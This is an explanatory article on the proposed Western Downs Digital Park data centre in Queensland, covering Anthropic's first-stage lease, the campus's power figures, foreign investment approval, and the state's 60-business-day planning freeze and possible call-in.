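# Anthropic's role as anchor tenant of the proposed Western Downs data centre in Queensland

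## The proposed data centre and the companies behind it

The Western Downs Digital Park is a proposed data centre campus at Kogan, near Dalby in southern Queensland, about 250 km west of Brisbane. Zerra DC, a Singapore developer, plans four large buildings there to house AI computers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a lease in September 2026, its first for a data centre in Australia. The finished campus would be worth about A$32 billion, according to press reports. Almost everyone who wrote to the local council about the plan objected or asked for a delay. On 27 November 2026, the Queensland government told the council not to decide the application for 60 business days, which pushes any decision into 2027.

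### The site and the plans

The proposed site is a 725.5-hectare property on the Dalby-Kogan Road, 37 km north-west of Dalby. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus*, the fullest press account of the planning documents, describes a working feedlot there, run by the Wambo Cattle Company, with room for 24,000 head. Accounts differ on whether the feedlot would stay. Craze (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*, writes that the campus would replace it, while Whiteman (2026), in *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust*, places the site behind it. The property may have room for both, since the data centre buildings would have about 20 hectares of floor space, under 3% of the property's area, though substations, roads and workers' housing would take up more land.

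Access to electricity largely explains the choice of such a remote site. The Braemar substation, part of the state's high-voltage network, is about 600 metres away. A 275-kilovolt line crosses the land and a 330-kilovolt line runs just to the south. Several gas-fired power stations and solar farms are nearby, as is the coal-fired Kogan Creek Power Station. W.Media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) describes the aim as shifting AI computing from Sydney and Melbourne to the places where the power is generated.

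Each of the four buildings would have 36,000 square metres of data-centre floor, according to *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. That makes 144,000 square metres in total. Real Estate Source gives about 195,000 for the whole campus, a figure that presumably includes offices and plant rooms.

The first stage is one building and much of its electrical equipment. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that it includes a battery-backed power system and a substation rated at 540 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a measure of how much power it can carry. Such batteries smooth the supply and keep the servers running through brief interruptions, and backup generators would cover longer ones. AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) also reports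 a 1,500-unit workers' village, which the application treats as temporary housing during construction. Zerra DC says it would cool the servers mainly with air, which needs far less water than the evaporative systems common elsewhere.

Three more buildings would follow, and Zerra DC expects all four stages to take about four to six years. The Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, told parliament in September, before the freeze, that the campus should open in 2027. Given Zerra DC's schedule, he must have meant only the first building.

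The data centre's reported value at full build-out is A$31.9 billion, while the economic assessment submitted with the application estimates construction costs at about A$14.5 billion before goods and services tax. Real Estate Source does not break down the difference, but equipment is the most likely explanation, because the servers and chips in an AI data centre usually cost more than the building. AAP's figure of "$32 million" should read "$32 billion".

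### Who does what

Zerra DC develops and operates large data centre campuses across the Asia-Pacific. It applied to the council through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd. Its second Australian proposal is a six-building campus on the old Ford factory site at Campbellfield in Melbourne. The Victorian government received the application for that campus on 25 April 2026, according to the Department of Transport and Planning's *Ministerial permit* (2026). Craze puts that project at A$1.1 billion, a small fraction of the Queensland one.

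Macquarie Capital, an arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, is a financial backer of the campus, according to Constantin (2026) in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*. Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, a newsletter article that draws on official registers, names Australian Data Centres, backed by the property group Dexus, as a developer alongside Zerra DC. Dexus published a stock-exchange notice, *Australian Data Centres* (2026), on 16 September, the same day the premier announced the lease.

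Anthropic's role is to rent. Reuters reported that it "will lease" a data centre on the campus, and Sean specifies that it has signed for stage one. AAP called the project a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic, but the other coverage does not support this. The mistake may have come from the joint statement the two companies issued after the freeze, which does not show that Anthropic owns any of the data centre.

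EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) describes Anthropic as the project's "intended" anchor tenant. An anchor tenant is the main customer, whose long lease makes it possible to finance a property project. It pays rent and need not own any of the project.

Developers want an anchor tenant early because they have to pay for land, grid connections and construction years before they collect any rent, and they borrow most of the money. Without a tenant, a lender has to guess whether anyone will want the building, and at what price. That guess is harder than usual here, since a hall wired for hundreds of megawatts in a cattle district has few other uses. Once a tenant signs a lease, the lender can base the size of the loan on the agreed payments, and mainly has to judge whether the tenant will still be able to pay in ten or fifteen years. The lease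 therefore tends to come before the loan, and a developer that loses its anchor tenant may lose its financing too.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, describes an American arrangement from August with the same division of roles, in which Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, pay for the buildings and Anthropic pays rent. The terms in Queensland may differ, but a simple tenancy there would be unsurprising.

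It is less clear what Anthropic would do with the servers. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, mentions only "AI workloads", which could mean training new models or inference, which is running finished models to answer users. Inference benefits from being near users because replies arrive a little sooner. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, so how much Anthropic needs a site in Australia depends partly on the mix of the two.

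None of these companies can build without planning approval. Western Downs Regional Council, led by Mayor Andrew Smith, assesses the application. Queensland's planning minister can "call in" the application, which means taking it from the council and deciding it. Howland (2026) reports in *State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park* that the government is considering a call-in.

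### 1.44, 2.16 or 3.24 gigawatts

Press coverage puts the size of the campus at 1.44, 2.16 or 3.24 gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW). The differences are large enough to change the argument about the project, but most articles give one figure without explaining what it measures.

Most of the confusion about the project's size comes from conflating computing load with peak demand, and the campus in the application with a larger one that Zerra DC envisages. Computing load is the power used by the servers alone, while peak demand is the most power the whole site could draw at once, including cooling and other equipment. The application proposes four buildings, but Real Estate Source found two further 360 MW buildings in the planning documents.

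The best-supported figure is 1.44 GW, the computing load of the four buildings at 360 MW each. It appears in both the council application and the developer's filing with the federal environment regulator.

The 2.16 GW figure has two explanations, and both may be right. Real Estate Source gives it as the computing load of six buildings (6 × 360 MW). MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) instead calls it the peak capacity of the four buildings, and EconoTimes likewise gives it as the electricity demand that a four-building campus could reach. The first-stage substation's rating suggests how both could be true. It is 540 MVA, one and a half times the 360 MW of servers in the first building. If every building gets the same allowance, four need 2.16 GW and six need 3.24 GW, which matches the "maximum power demand" in Howland (2026),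 *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval*.

| | Computing load | Peak demand, inferred from the substation |
|---|---|---|
| First building | 0.36 GW | 0.54 GW |
| Four buildings (the application) | 1.44 GW | 2.16 GW |
| Six buildings (possible later size) | 2.16 GW | 3.24 GW |

The figures in the right-hand column are inferred, although their match with the published numbers is unlikely to be a coincidence. The real draw would probably be lower, because a substation rated at 540 MVA delivers 540 MW only under ideal electrical conditions, and engineers normally leave some capacity spare. MacroBusiness' estimate of up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day provides a rough check. It averages just under 2 GW, which is more than 1.44 GW of servers could use by themselves and slightly below the 2.16 GW peak.

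If this reading is correct, 3.24 GW describes a campus 50% larger than the one the council is considering, and citing it against the current application overstates the load by the same proportion. The 1.44 GW figure leaves out cooling, which the grid must also supply, so the four buildings' demand on the grid is up to 2.16 GW.

### The claim to be Australia's largest

Most of the coverage calls the campus Australia's largest data centre, or says it would be. Craze attributes the claim to the project's proponents. Constantin, following Reuters, says only that it would be among the biggest.

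The four buildings planned at Kogan would have nine-tenths as much capacity as all of Australia's operating data centres combined, and the first building alone would have more than a fifth. Constantin puts that combined capacity at about 1.6 GW across 163 data centres, an average of roughly 10 MW each. But forecasts cited in the same article put the national total at 3.9 GW by 2030, before Zerra DC could finish the campus on its own timetable.

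Individual competing sites are also smaller. AirTrunk, a data centre operator, has a campus in Western Sydney of a little over 320 MW, which was billed in 2021 as the biggest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* describes a A$3.1 billion centre that the company CDC plans at Marsden Park in Sydney. That is about a tenth of the value reported for Kogan.

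Other proposals come closer in size. An objector's submission on the NSW Planning Portal puts one Sydney project at 1.2 GW, which would make it close in size to the Queensland campus, but an opponent's figure is weak evidence, and it is not clear whether it refers to the servers or the whole site. The NSW Planning Portal's *Kurri Kurri Data Centre* gives an official figure of 540 MW for the total power consumption of a plan at a former aluminium plant in the Hunter region. The comparable total at Kogan is 2.16 GW, not 1.44 GW, so the Queensland campus is about four times the size.

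Compared with these rivals, the campus can therefore be called the largest proposed, but not yet the largest, because it has not been built. It would earn that label only if all four buildings went ahead. If Zerra DC built only the stage that Anthropic has signed for, the campus would be a 360 MW site, about the same size as AirTrunk's Sydney campus.

### From application to freeze

The project went from application to freeze in fifteen weeks, but it may have begun earlier. PlanningAlerts' *1933 Dalby-Kogan Road Kogan QLD* shows a separate application to the council for "Major Electricity Infrastructure" at the same address. The listing does not include the applicant's name, so the link to Zerra DC is a guess.

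The federal regulator, the National Environmental Protection Agency, decided that the project was not a "controlled action", meaning that it was unlikely to do significant harm to the things national environment law protects, such as threatened species and listed wetlands. The project therefore needed no full federal assessment. Several outlets incorrectly reported that the federal government had given the campus environmental approval. The decision did not endorse the project as a whole, and it left the planning application with the council.

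- **16 August 2026:** Western Downs Regional Council receives the application.
- **16 September:** Crisafulli announces Anthropic's lease in the Queensland parliament. EconoTimes dates the news to 15 September, probably because of the time difference with the United States.
- **28 September:** The federal environmental check begins.
- **11 November:** The period for public submissions to the council closes.
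- **25 November:** The federal regulator decides, after 58 days, that the project needs no further assessment under national environment law.
- **27 November:** Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier, orders the freeze in an extraordinary issue of the Government Gazette. AAP described it as a 60-day or two-month stay, but the order counts business days, which makes it at least twelve weeks.

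## What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic appears to have agreed to rent the first of the four buildings, mainly for inference, on a long lease that still needs foreign investment approval. The Queensland premier announced an agreement in parliament, and Anthropic later put its name to a statement about the project, but the details come from unnamed sources and the trade press. Press coverage does not give the lease's rent, length or conditions.

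### The announcement and Anthropic's own words

David Crisafulli told parliament on 16 September 2026 that Anthropic had that day signed "an historic agreement" for its first data centre in Australia, according to a Reuters story published by Dunya News. His statement is the firmest evidence of a deal, but it does not establish what Anthropic signed, because "agreement" could mean a full lease or a short outline of terms.

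Crisafulli also had a political interest in the deal. AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026) recounts that he had met Anthropic in the United States and promoted the result as a major coup. AAP describes the deal as between Anthropic and the Queensland government, but other accounts name Zerra DC as the landlord. The day after the announcement, Mayor Andrew Smith stressed that the project still needed approval.

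Anthropic has said very little. Reuters could not reach the company on the day of the announcement, and two months later it declined to comment for Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). Zerra DC's spokesperson commented for that story on the objections but not the lease. Constantin reports that after the freeze, Anthropic and the Western Downs Digital Park said in their joint statement that they were confident of continuing to work with the state on "a complex and significant project". The statement links Anthropic to the campus and suggests that the freeze had not made it withdraw, but the quoted parts contain no terms.

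Anthropic was more open about its American venture with Macquarie and GIC than about the Queensland campus. The joint press release that Macquarie (2026) published in August describes Anthropic as the American venture's anchor tenant under long-term agreements. It was news reports that called Anthropic the anchor tenant in Queensland.

### What unnamed sources told Reuters

Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that Anthropic had signed a lease with Zerra DC and that the campus would begin opening in stages in 2027. They also said Zerra DC had promised to arrange renewable power and pay for its own grid connection. Kanchwala's article in English and 李's in Chinese, *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, both summarise the Reuters report, so they do not independently confirm it.

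Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026), citing the property news site Mingtiandi, reports that Anthropic's Australian subsidiary agreed to lease the first stage of the campus. Sean's newsletter account matches this. The lease would give Anthropic 360 MW, a quarter of the computing load in the application.

Anthropic's lease covers only the first stage of the campus, although some coverage implies that it covers the whole site. Voltgrid News, for example, refers to a 1.4 GW campus "leased to Anthropic" before explaining that the lease is limited to the first stage. That stage is probably a single 360 MW building. Oladimeji lists two of the later buildings as 1B and 2A, so "stage one" could mean 1A and 1B together, or 720 MW, but the same article describes phase one as a single building.

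### Inference rather than training

The data centre would be mainly for inference. Kanchwala writes that one source told Reuters it was for inference "rather than training", while 李 says it is mainly for inference. The evidence is thin, but it is consistent with AAP's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026), which reports that Anthropic would use the data centre to run Claude.

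Australian copyright law makes the report more plausible. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text and other material, and Australia has no broad exception that lets AI companies do this without permission. Anthropic has lobbied Australian officials to change the law. The federal government had ruled out the changes Anthropic would need to train models locally, according to Capital Brief's *Turning point*. An OpenAI executive cited the same obstacle as a reason not to invest in training centres in Australia. Inference raises fewer of these problems because a company can train a model abroad and bring the finished version to Australia.

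The law could change, however. In September, AAP reported on a leaked document showing that the government was considering letting AI companies train on creators' work unless the creators opted out. Large training runs need very fast connections between thousands of chips, but a data centre with those connections can use much of the same equipment for both training and inference. The "data centres" and "training centres" that AAP contrasts are therefore not distinct kinds of building. Unless the lease restricts how Anthropic uses the building, its present plan to use it for "mainly inference" does not rule out training there later.

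### Foreign investment approval

Anthropic's lease still needed foreign investment approval on 28 November, the day after the freeze began, according to Voltgrid News. 李 had reported the same requirement in September. There is no sign of a decision since, although the government does not usually announce decisions on individual applications.

Foreign investment approval is federal clearance for certain purchases and leases by foreign companies. The rules cover interests in Australian land, according to Allens' *Overview of Australia’s foreign investment approval (FIRB) regime*. A lease generally counts as an interest in land if it is likely to last more than five years. The reported need for approval therefore fits AAP's description of the lease as "long-term", though it does not show how long the lease is.

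The Foreign Investment Review Board examines each proposal and advises the federal treasurer, who decides. The treasurer can block an investment or attach conditions, which often concern tax or data security. A proposal goes ahead unless the treasurer finds it contrary to the national interest or national security, and the "overwhelming majority" are approved, according to the Australian Government's *Australia's foreign investment policy* (2026).

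Approval is therefore likely, but it would not settle the planning dispute. The treasurer would decide whether Anthropic may hold the lease, while the council or the state decides whether Zerra DC may build. A refusal would leave the campus without its anchor tenant but would not prevent its construction. The federal environmental decision in November did not deal with the lease.

### The terms that remain unknown

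Much of the argument about the campus depends on terms the press has not reported. The table lists what is known about each term and why it matters.

| Term | What the press has reported | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | No figure | It affects how much Zerra DC can borrow and what the site costs Anthropic |
| Length | "Long-term", according to AAP | A longer lease reassures lenders but commits Anthropic to a building it may outgrow |
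| Share of the campus | The first stage, according to Voltgrid News; nothing about options on later buildings | It determines whether Anthropic's rent supports a 360 MW site or a 1.44 GW one |
| Start date | The campus would open in stages from 2027; no date for the first rent payment | A late start would delay Zerra DC's income and Anthropic's computing capacity |
| Chips | Neither the type nor the buyer | Chips can cost more than the building, and their type affects how much work it can do |
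| Exclusivity | Nothing | Zerra DC might be free to court other tenants, or Anthropic to replace the site with another |
| Binding force | Foreign investment approval is outstanding; no other condition is known | It determines whether either side can leave if planning approval is late or refused |

A lender would want to know who pays the rent if the tenant, Anthropic's Australian subsidiary, cannot, because a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's rent. Landlords often ask the parent or another financially strong company for a guarantee. In the United States, Anthropic has discussed financial support for its leases from Google, one of its investors, according to Sydney Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. No similar arrangement is publicly known in Queensland.

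According to the same article, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen "preliminary" lease agreements in the United States by June. A company can sign an agreement well before it has a final lease, so Crisafulli's announcement does not show whether the Queensland agreement is binding.

### How leases signed before approval usually work

What follows is general practice in commercial property. It is not known which of these terms, if any, are in Anthropic's agreement.

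A company that wants space in an unbuilt building usually signs an "agreement for lease", a contract to take a lease once the developer has finished the building to an agreed standard. The lease and rent normally start at or soon after handover. Journalists often call the first contract a lease because the tenant has committed in principle.

The contract usually lists conditions that the parties must meet before the main obligations take effect. For a data centre, these might include planning permission, a grid connection and the developer's financing. A foreign tenant would normally add foreign investment approval, which it needs to acquire the interest in land. Each condition tends to name a party that must make a reasonable effort to meet it. A developer could not, for example, neglect its planning application and then withdraw from the contract because it had not received permission.

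Each important condition also has a deadline, often called a sunset date. If the condition is not met by then, one or both parties may withdraw, often without paying compensation. For example, if a contract required planning permission by the end of June 2027 and it had not been granted by then, the tenant could leave in July or agree to a later date, perhaps in return for lower rent. Some contracts extend the deadline automatically when a government causes the delay.

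A planning authority might also attach conditions to its permission, such as limits on noise or water use, or a requirement that the developer build in smaller stages. Contracts often let a party reject a permission whose conditions would make the building much more expensive or less useful. A party can usually also waive a contract condition that protects it.

An agreement of this kind is partly binding once it is signed. The duties to seek approvals and keep the terms confidential apply immediately, as does any promise not to deal with rivals, but the duty to pay rent does not yet apply. If Anthropic signed such a contract, the September announcement was accurate, but Anthropic may owe no rent unless the data centre goes ahead.

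### The search that came before the lease

Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted computing capacity in Australia before it signed. When it announced plans for a Sydney office, it said it was "exploring opportunities to expand our compute capacity in Australia", as quoted in The Nightly's *AI giant Anthropic to set up Sydney office*. On 1 April 2026 it signed a memorandum with the Australian Government on AI cooperation. Anthropic then said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy "throughout the country", according to The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says exploring Australia data centre investments*.

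The memorandum did not commit Anthropic to any site, and its text describes it as a statement of intent without legal effect. According to w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity*, it records that Anthropic wanted to work with the government on infrastructure planning and saw a need for more power supply and transmission.

Anthropic was also interested in New South Wales. USSC's *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW* discusses internal state government emails that show interest in up to 5 GW there, almost fourteen times the computing load of the first building at Kogan. Interest is easy to express, so the figure is better read as the upper end of Anthropic's ambitions than as a plan.

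The Australian Financial Review reported a more concrete plan in July. According to the summary in *Anthropic's $21.6b Aussie grab* (Switzer, 2026), Anthropic was seeking 1.4 GW of capacity at a cost of A$21.6 billion and had sent a request for proposals to five data centre operators: CDC, AirTrunk, NextDC, Iren and Stack. The newspaper expected CDC to win the largest share, though Anthropic might divide the work among four or five companies.

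The Western Downs Digital Park fits Anthropic's reported checklist well. Anthropic asked bidders whether they had land for four or more buildings away from homes and schools, and how they had met the energy needs of projects above 300 MW. Zerra DC plans four buildings of 360 MW each on a rural property, which would give the campus a computing load of 1.44 GW.

Even so, the July report almost certainly did not concern this site. Neither Zerra DC nor its partner, Australian Data Centres, was among the five companies. Anthropic might also split the contract among several operators, which fits a national search better than a single campus. Zerra DC may have joined the search later, or Anthropic may have approached it separately.

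It is also unclear whether the Queensland lease counts towards the 1.4 GW. If it does, the first building would supply about a quarter of that, and Anthropic would have to find just over 1 GW elsewhere. Belinda Dennett, who heads the industry group Data Centres Australia, warned Capital Brief that investment on that scale would depend on practical matters such as reliable energy and the speed of grid connections.

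### Why A$32 billion is not Anthropic's bill

The press values the whole campus at about A$32 billion, or roughly A$22 billion per gigawatt of computing load (32 ÷ 1.44 = 22.2). Two other figures in the coverage give quite different results.

| Figure | Amount | Capacity | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported value of the finished campus | A$32 billion | 1.44 GW | A$22 billion |
| Estimated construction cost of the campus | A$14.5 billion | 1.44 GW | A$10 billion |
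| Anthropic's Australian plan, as reported in July | A$21.6 billion | 1.4 GW | A$15 billion |

No published breakdown shows whether the A$32 billion includes chips, but it is probably too low to include a full set. Common industry estimates put a fully equipped AI data centre at around US$50 billion per gigawatt, with chips as the largest item. That is about A$70 billion at November's exchange rate, more than three times Kogan's figure per gigawatt. The campus's value exceeds its construction cost by about A$12 billion per gigawatt, which could pay for power and cooling equipment and perhaps some of the servers, but not for four buildings full of current AI chips.

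No one has spent the A$32 billion yet. AAP reported in September that Zerra DC had "forked out about $30 billion", but that cannot be right, because the campus has no planning permission.

If Anthropic rents one of the four buildings, its part of the campus is worth about A$8 billion if the campus's value is divided equally, or somewhat more if the first stage includes equipment that the later ones share. Zerra DC and its backers would raise that money, and Anthropic would repay them gradually through rent, which would also have to cover their interest and profit. Anthropic might have to buy or rent the chips separately. At the industry's usual prices, 360 MW of chips would cost more than the building, so Anthropic's total spending at Kogan could well exceed A$8 billion, even though it would own none of the campus.

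## How Queensland froze the decision and what can follow

The freeze bars Western Downs Regional Council from deciding the application until about 10 March 2027. The application stays with the council, and is not refused, unless the planning minister calls it in before that date. Queensland is meanwhile writing new rules for data centres, which may or may not apply to the application Zerra DC lodged in August.

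### What the minister ordered

Jarrod Bleijie, the deputy premier and planning minister, published his direction to the council in extraordinary issue No. 72 of the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. Section 95 of the Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016* (2025) lets the minister direct a council not to decide an application for a stated period of at least 20 business days. Bleijie set the period at 60 business days.

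He had to give reasons and name a state interest, which is an economic or environmental interest of the state or part of it, but he did not have to consult the council or warn Zerra DC. According to AAP, the purpose is to assess the campus's economic and environmental effects against the state interest, and the reasons include electricity supply and water security.

AAP also quotes the direction's description of the campus as "a complex and significant project". The phrase is weak evidence of Bleijie's opinion of the campus, because he used almost the same words about three wind farms in January 2025. The companies' joint statement, as quoted by Constantin, contains the same phrase, perhaps taken from the direction.

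The council may not approve or refuse the application during the freeze. The formal process stopped on the day of the direction and will resume from the same point. Council staff can presumably keep reading the submissions and technical reports, and Bleijie said the government would keep working with the council on the assessment. Zerra DC can use the time to prepare more evidence.

A refusal would be a decision on the merits of the campus, and Zerra DC could challenge it in the state's Planning and Environment Court. The freeze contains no finding for or against the project, so Zerra DC has no such decision to appeal.

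If Bleijie does nothing more, the council's process restarts the day after the freeze ends. The council could then make a decision but wouldn't have to, since the mayor had said it had no deadline, according to Sean. Bleijie must also table a report in parliament within 14 sitting days, explaining the direction. Parliament sits only in some weeks of the year, so the report could appear after the freeze ends.

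### When the freeze ends

Business days under Queensland planning law exclude weekends, public holidays and the period from 20 December to 5 January. The result below is counted from the first working day after the direction.

| Period | Business days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November to 18 December 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| 19 December to 5 January (weekend, then Christmas exclusion) | 0 | 15 |
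| 6 to 31 January 2027 (Australia Day, 26 January, is a holiday) | 17 | 32 |
| February | 20 | 52 |
| 1 to 10 March | 8 | 60 |

The last day of the freeze is therefore Wednesday 10 March 2027, and the council's process would restart on 11 March. Both dates could be off by a day if the direction starts the count differently. Without the Christmas exclusion, the freeze would end on 25 February.

That makes the freeze 103 calendar days long. AAP reported a "60-day freeze", which would have ended six weeks earlier, on 26 January. Bleijie can end the freeze sooner by calling in the application or giving the council another direction.

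### What a call-in would involve

Howland's report that the state is considering a call-in may be only weak evidence that Bleijie plans one. Whenever a minister directs a council not to decide an application, the direction must state that the minister may call the application in during the freeze, whether or not the minister plans to.

Under the Planning Act, a call-in takes several steps:

1. The minister gives notice of a proposed call-in to the council, the applicant, the government agencies involved and every submitter he knows of.
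2. Those people can make representations, which he must consider.
3. He issues a call-in notice within 20 business days after the period for representations ends. The notice gives his reasons, names the point from which the process restarts, and settles whether he or the council will do the assessment.
4. He decides the application within 30 business days of the last procedural step, or 50 if he extends the period.

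The third step has to happen before the freeze ends, so the practical deadline for starting a call-in is earlier than 10 March. How much earlier depends on the time allowed for representations, which the government sets by regulation. If that period were 15 business days, the minimum for a similar ministerial power in the same Act, Bleijie would have to send the first notice by about 17 February, or sooner to leave time to read several hundred responses.

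Normally a minister can call in an application even after a council has decided it, but Bleijie will lose that option when the freeze expires. If he lets the 60 days run out and the council then approves the campus, he cannot use a call-in to overturn the approval. He might try to keep the option by issuing a second freeze before the first one ends. Section 95 does not expressly forbid a second freeze, but it does not clearly allow one to extend the time for a call-in, and Zerra DC could ask a court to decide.

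A call-in would give Bleijie much more freedom than the council has. He could consider anything he thought relevant and disregard the advice of other government agencies. Unlike the council, he would not have to assess the application against the planning scheme, which sets the local rules for land use.

A call-in would also change who could go to court. The law firm Gadens explains that anyone who made a valid submission on a publicly notified application can appeal against the decision without showing that the project would harm them. With more than 600 submissions, an appeal against a council approval is likely. There is generally no such right against a minister's decision on a called-in application, which leaves only judicial review, where a court examines only whether the decision was lawful. Approval by call-in could therefore spare Zerra DC a long court case, but a refusal would be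 very hard to reverse.

### The state's unfinished rules for data centres

Queensland has no planning rules specific to data centres, whereas New South Wales has a state-level category for those above 15 MW. A Queensland council has to treat a data centre as a use its planning scheme already recognises, usually industrial or research and technology. Gadens says large data centres typically go through impact assessment, the more demanding of the state's two kinds of assessment, which requires public notice and lets the council consider any relevant matter.

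Constantin, relaying Reuters, says the state has two pieces of work to finish. One is a planning framework for weighing how data centres affect electricity, water and local communities. The other is a set of rules under which the state, rather than regional councils, would approve data centres, and developers would have to prove that the community backs them. Bleijie's statement on the freeze suggests some of his tests, as he wants data centres that "help lower power prices and protect our water and data sovereignty".

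No published text defines what would count as community backing, but Queensland has already imposed something similar on renewable energy. In 2025 parliament created a system that requires certain projects to have a social impact assessment, a study of how the project would affect people nearby, and a community benefit agreement, a contract setting out what the developer will provide locally. According to a Queensland Government factsheet, regulations can prescribe which kinds of development the system covers, so the government could probably add data centres without a new Act of parliament.

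A benefit agreement would be a fairly weak test of support. The council is usually the other party, so Zerra DC could meet the requirement by agreeing terms with it even if most residents opposed the campus. The requirement would also give the council a bargaining position after it had lost the power to decide. If Queensland instead asks for evidence of what residents think, Zerra DC has a much harder task, because 625 of the 627 submissions to the council objected or sought a delay, according to Howland.

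Parliament has already ruled out one faster route to approval. In August 2026 it passed a law creating "State strategic projects", for which ministers can modify other state laws and limit appeals by third parties. While the bill was before parliament, the law firm Gadens thought a data centre could qualify. Allens (2026), another law firm, reports that the final version excludes data centres operated for a commercial purpose, and Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and state strategic projects legislation* confirms this. The government could still declare the campus a "coordinated project", which would put the state's Coordinator-General in charge of the assessment. According to Gadens, it had never done so for a data centre as of August.

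### Whether new rules would reach an existing application

Zerra DC lodged its application before any of these rules existed. A Queensland council normally assesses an application against the planning rules in force when the applicant lodged it, although it may give some weight to later changes. Unless something changed that default, the council would decide the campus application largely under the present rules.

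The government has overridden the default before. In December 2025 the Queensland Government (2025) announced that the State Assessment and Referral Agency, part of the planning department, would assess large batteries under new rules. Developers with existing applications for batteries over 50 MW had to complete a social impact assessment and a community benefit agreement before lodging an application with the agency. Councils continued to assess applications for smaller batteries. The government described this as consistent with the earlier treatment of solar farms. The Planning Act also has a section on regulations for "pre-existing applications".

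If Queensland treats data centres the same way, the rules will almost certainly apply to the campus. Its first building alone would have 360 MW of servers, seven times the battery threshold. Zerra DC would then have to commission the social study, negotiate the agreement and apply again to the state. That would probably take far longer than the freeze.

This is a forecast based on two earlier cases. The government has not published transitional rules for data centres, and it has a reason to be more lenient here because the premier announced Anthropic's lease. It could exempt applications lodged before a certain date, or require the agreement but leave the decision with the council.

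A call-in would make the question less important. Bleijie could consider anything relevant, so he could assess the campus against the new framework, or even a draft of it, whether or not the rules formally applied.

National Cabinet, the forum of Australia's federal, state and territory leaders, has also endorsed mandatory standards for the energy, water and land use of large data centres. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, Clayton Utz expects the federal legislation in early 2027, when the freeze ends. Planning approval from Queensland would not exempt the campus from any federal requirements that applied to it.

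### What the federal decision covered

The federal regulator found that the campus needed no full assessment two days before the freeze. The two decisions were about different questions, so the freeze did not contradict the finding.

Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation (EPBC) Act, only a "controlled action" goes through a full assessment, after which the federal government approves or refuses it. Zerra DC's referral (EPBC 2026/10667) never reached that stage, so the government had nothing to approve.

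A June notice about other projects in the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists decisions of this type under the heading "not requiring approval". Approvals appear under a separate heading and a different section of the Act.

Power prices, noise, traffic and workers' housing are not among the matters the Act protects. Greenhouse gas emissions do not trigger an assessment by themselves, and the Act's protection for water resources applies to coal and gas projects. The regulator therefore had little or no reason to examine electricity supply and water security, the two subjects Bleijie named in his direction.

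The finding still helps Zerra DC because it removes a process that could have taken a year or more, along with the risk of a federal refusal on environmental grounds. But it applies only to the four-building campus that Zerra DC referred. The two further buildings in the planning documents might need a separate referral.

### What Bleijie did with two wind farms

Bleijie has used both of these powers before. On 16 January 2025 he stopped the state's planning chief executive from deciding applications for three wind farms and froze the applications for four months (Queensland Government Gazette, *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016*, 2025). One of the wind farms was Bungaban, planned for up to 204 turbines on land partly within the Western Downs council area.

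He released Bungaban after 48 days. In a second Queensland Government Gazette notice, also titled *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), he ordered a decision within 20 business days. He wrote that the developer had consulted widely before and after lodging the application, and he was satisfied that it could provide enough information about removing the turbines at the end of their life and about the effects of housing workers on the site. The state then approved the wind farm with conditions. The March notice did not release the other two projects.

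By contrast, Bleijie refused Moonlight Range, a wind farm planned near Rockhampton in central Queensland. The state's assessment agency had approved it in December 2024. Bleijie then called it in, which let him take over the application and reassess it, and refused it in May 2025, citing the concerns of local people.

The Bungaban case shows that a freeze need not last its full term or end badly for the developer. It also suggests what Zerra DC could do before March. Zerra DC's plans include a workers' village, so Bleijie may well ask about workers' housing again. Consultation is a bigger problem, because almost everyone in the official count objected to Zerra DC's proposal. Bungaban's application did not go through public notification, so the minister had no such count to explain away.

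Moonlight Range shows that Bleijie will refuse a large private investment even after the state's own officials have approved it, but it is a poor guide to how likely he is to refuse this one. His government was openly sceptical of wind farms, while the premier has promoted the Anthropic lease as an achievement. The timing also differs, because Bleijie stepped in at Moonlight Range after the approval, and at Kogan he would lose the power to do that when the freeze expires.

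Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and state officials originally made the decisions in all of the wind farm cases. At Kogan, Bleijie would be taking the decision from an elected council. That would do him some political harm, though less than usual because the mayor supported the freeze.

### The legal paths from here

The application can reach a decision in four main ways, which differ in who decides, how soon, and whether the losing side can appeal.

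| Path | Who decides | Timing | Appeal on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze runs out | The council | From 11 March 2027, with no fixed deadline | Open to Zerra DC and submitters |
| Further direction | The council, within limits set by the minister | At any time; an order to decide must allow at least 20 business days | Probably the same |
| Call-in | The minister | Late April or May 2027 if he waits until the last day and repeats no earlier steps | Generally none |
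| New state rules | Probably the State Assessment and Referral Agency | After Zerra DC meets the new requirements | Depends on the rules |

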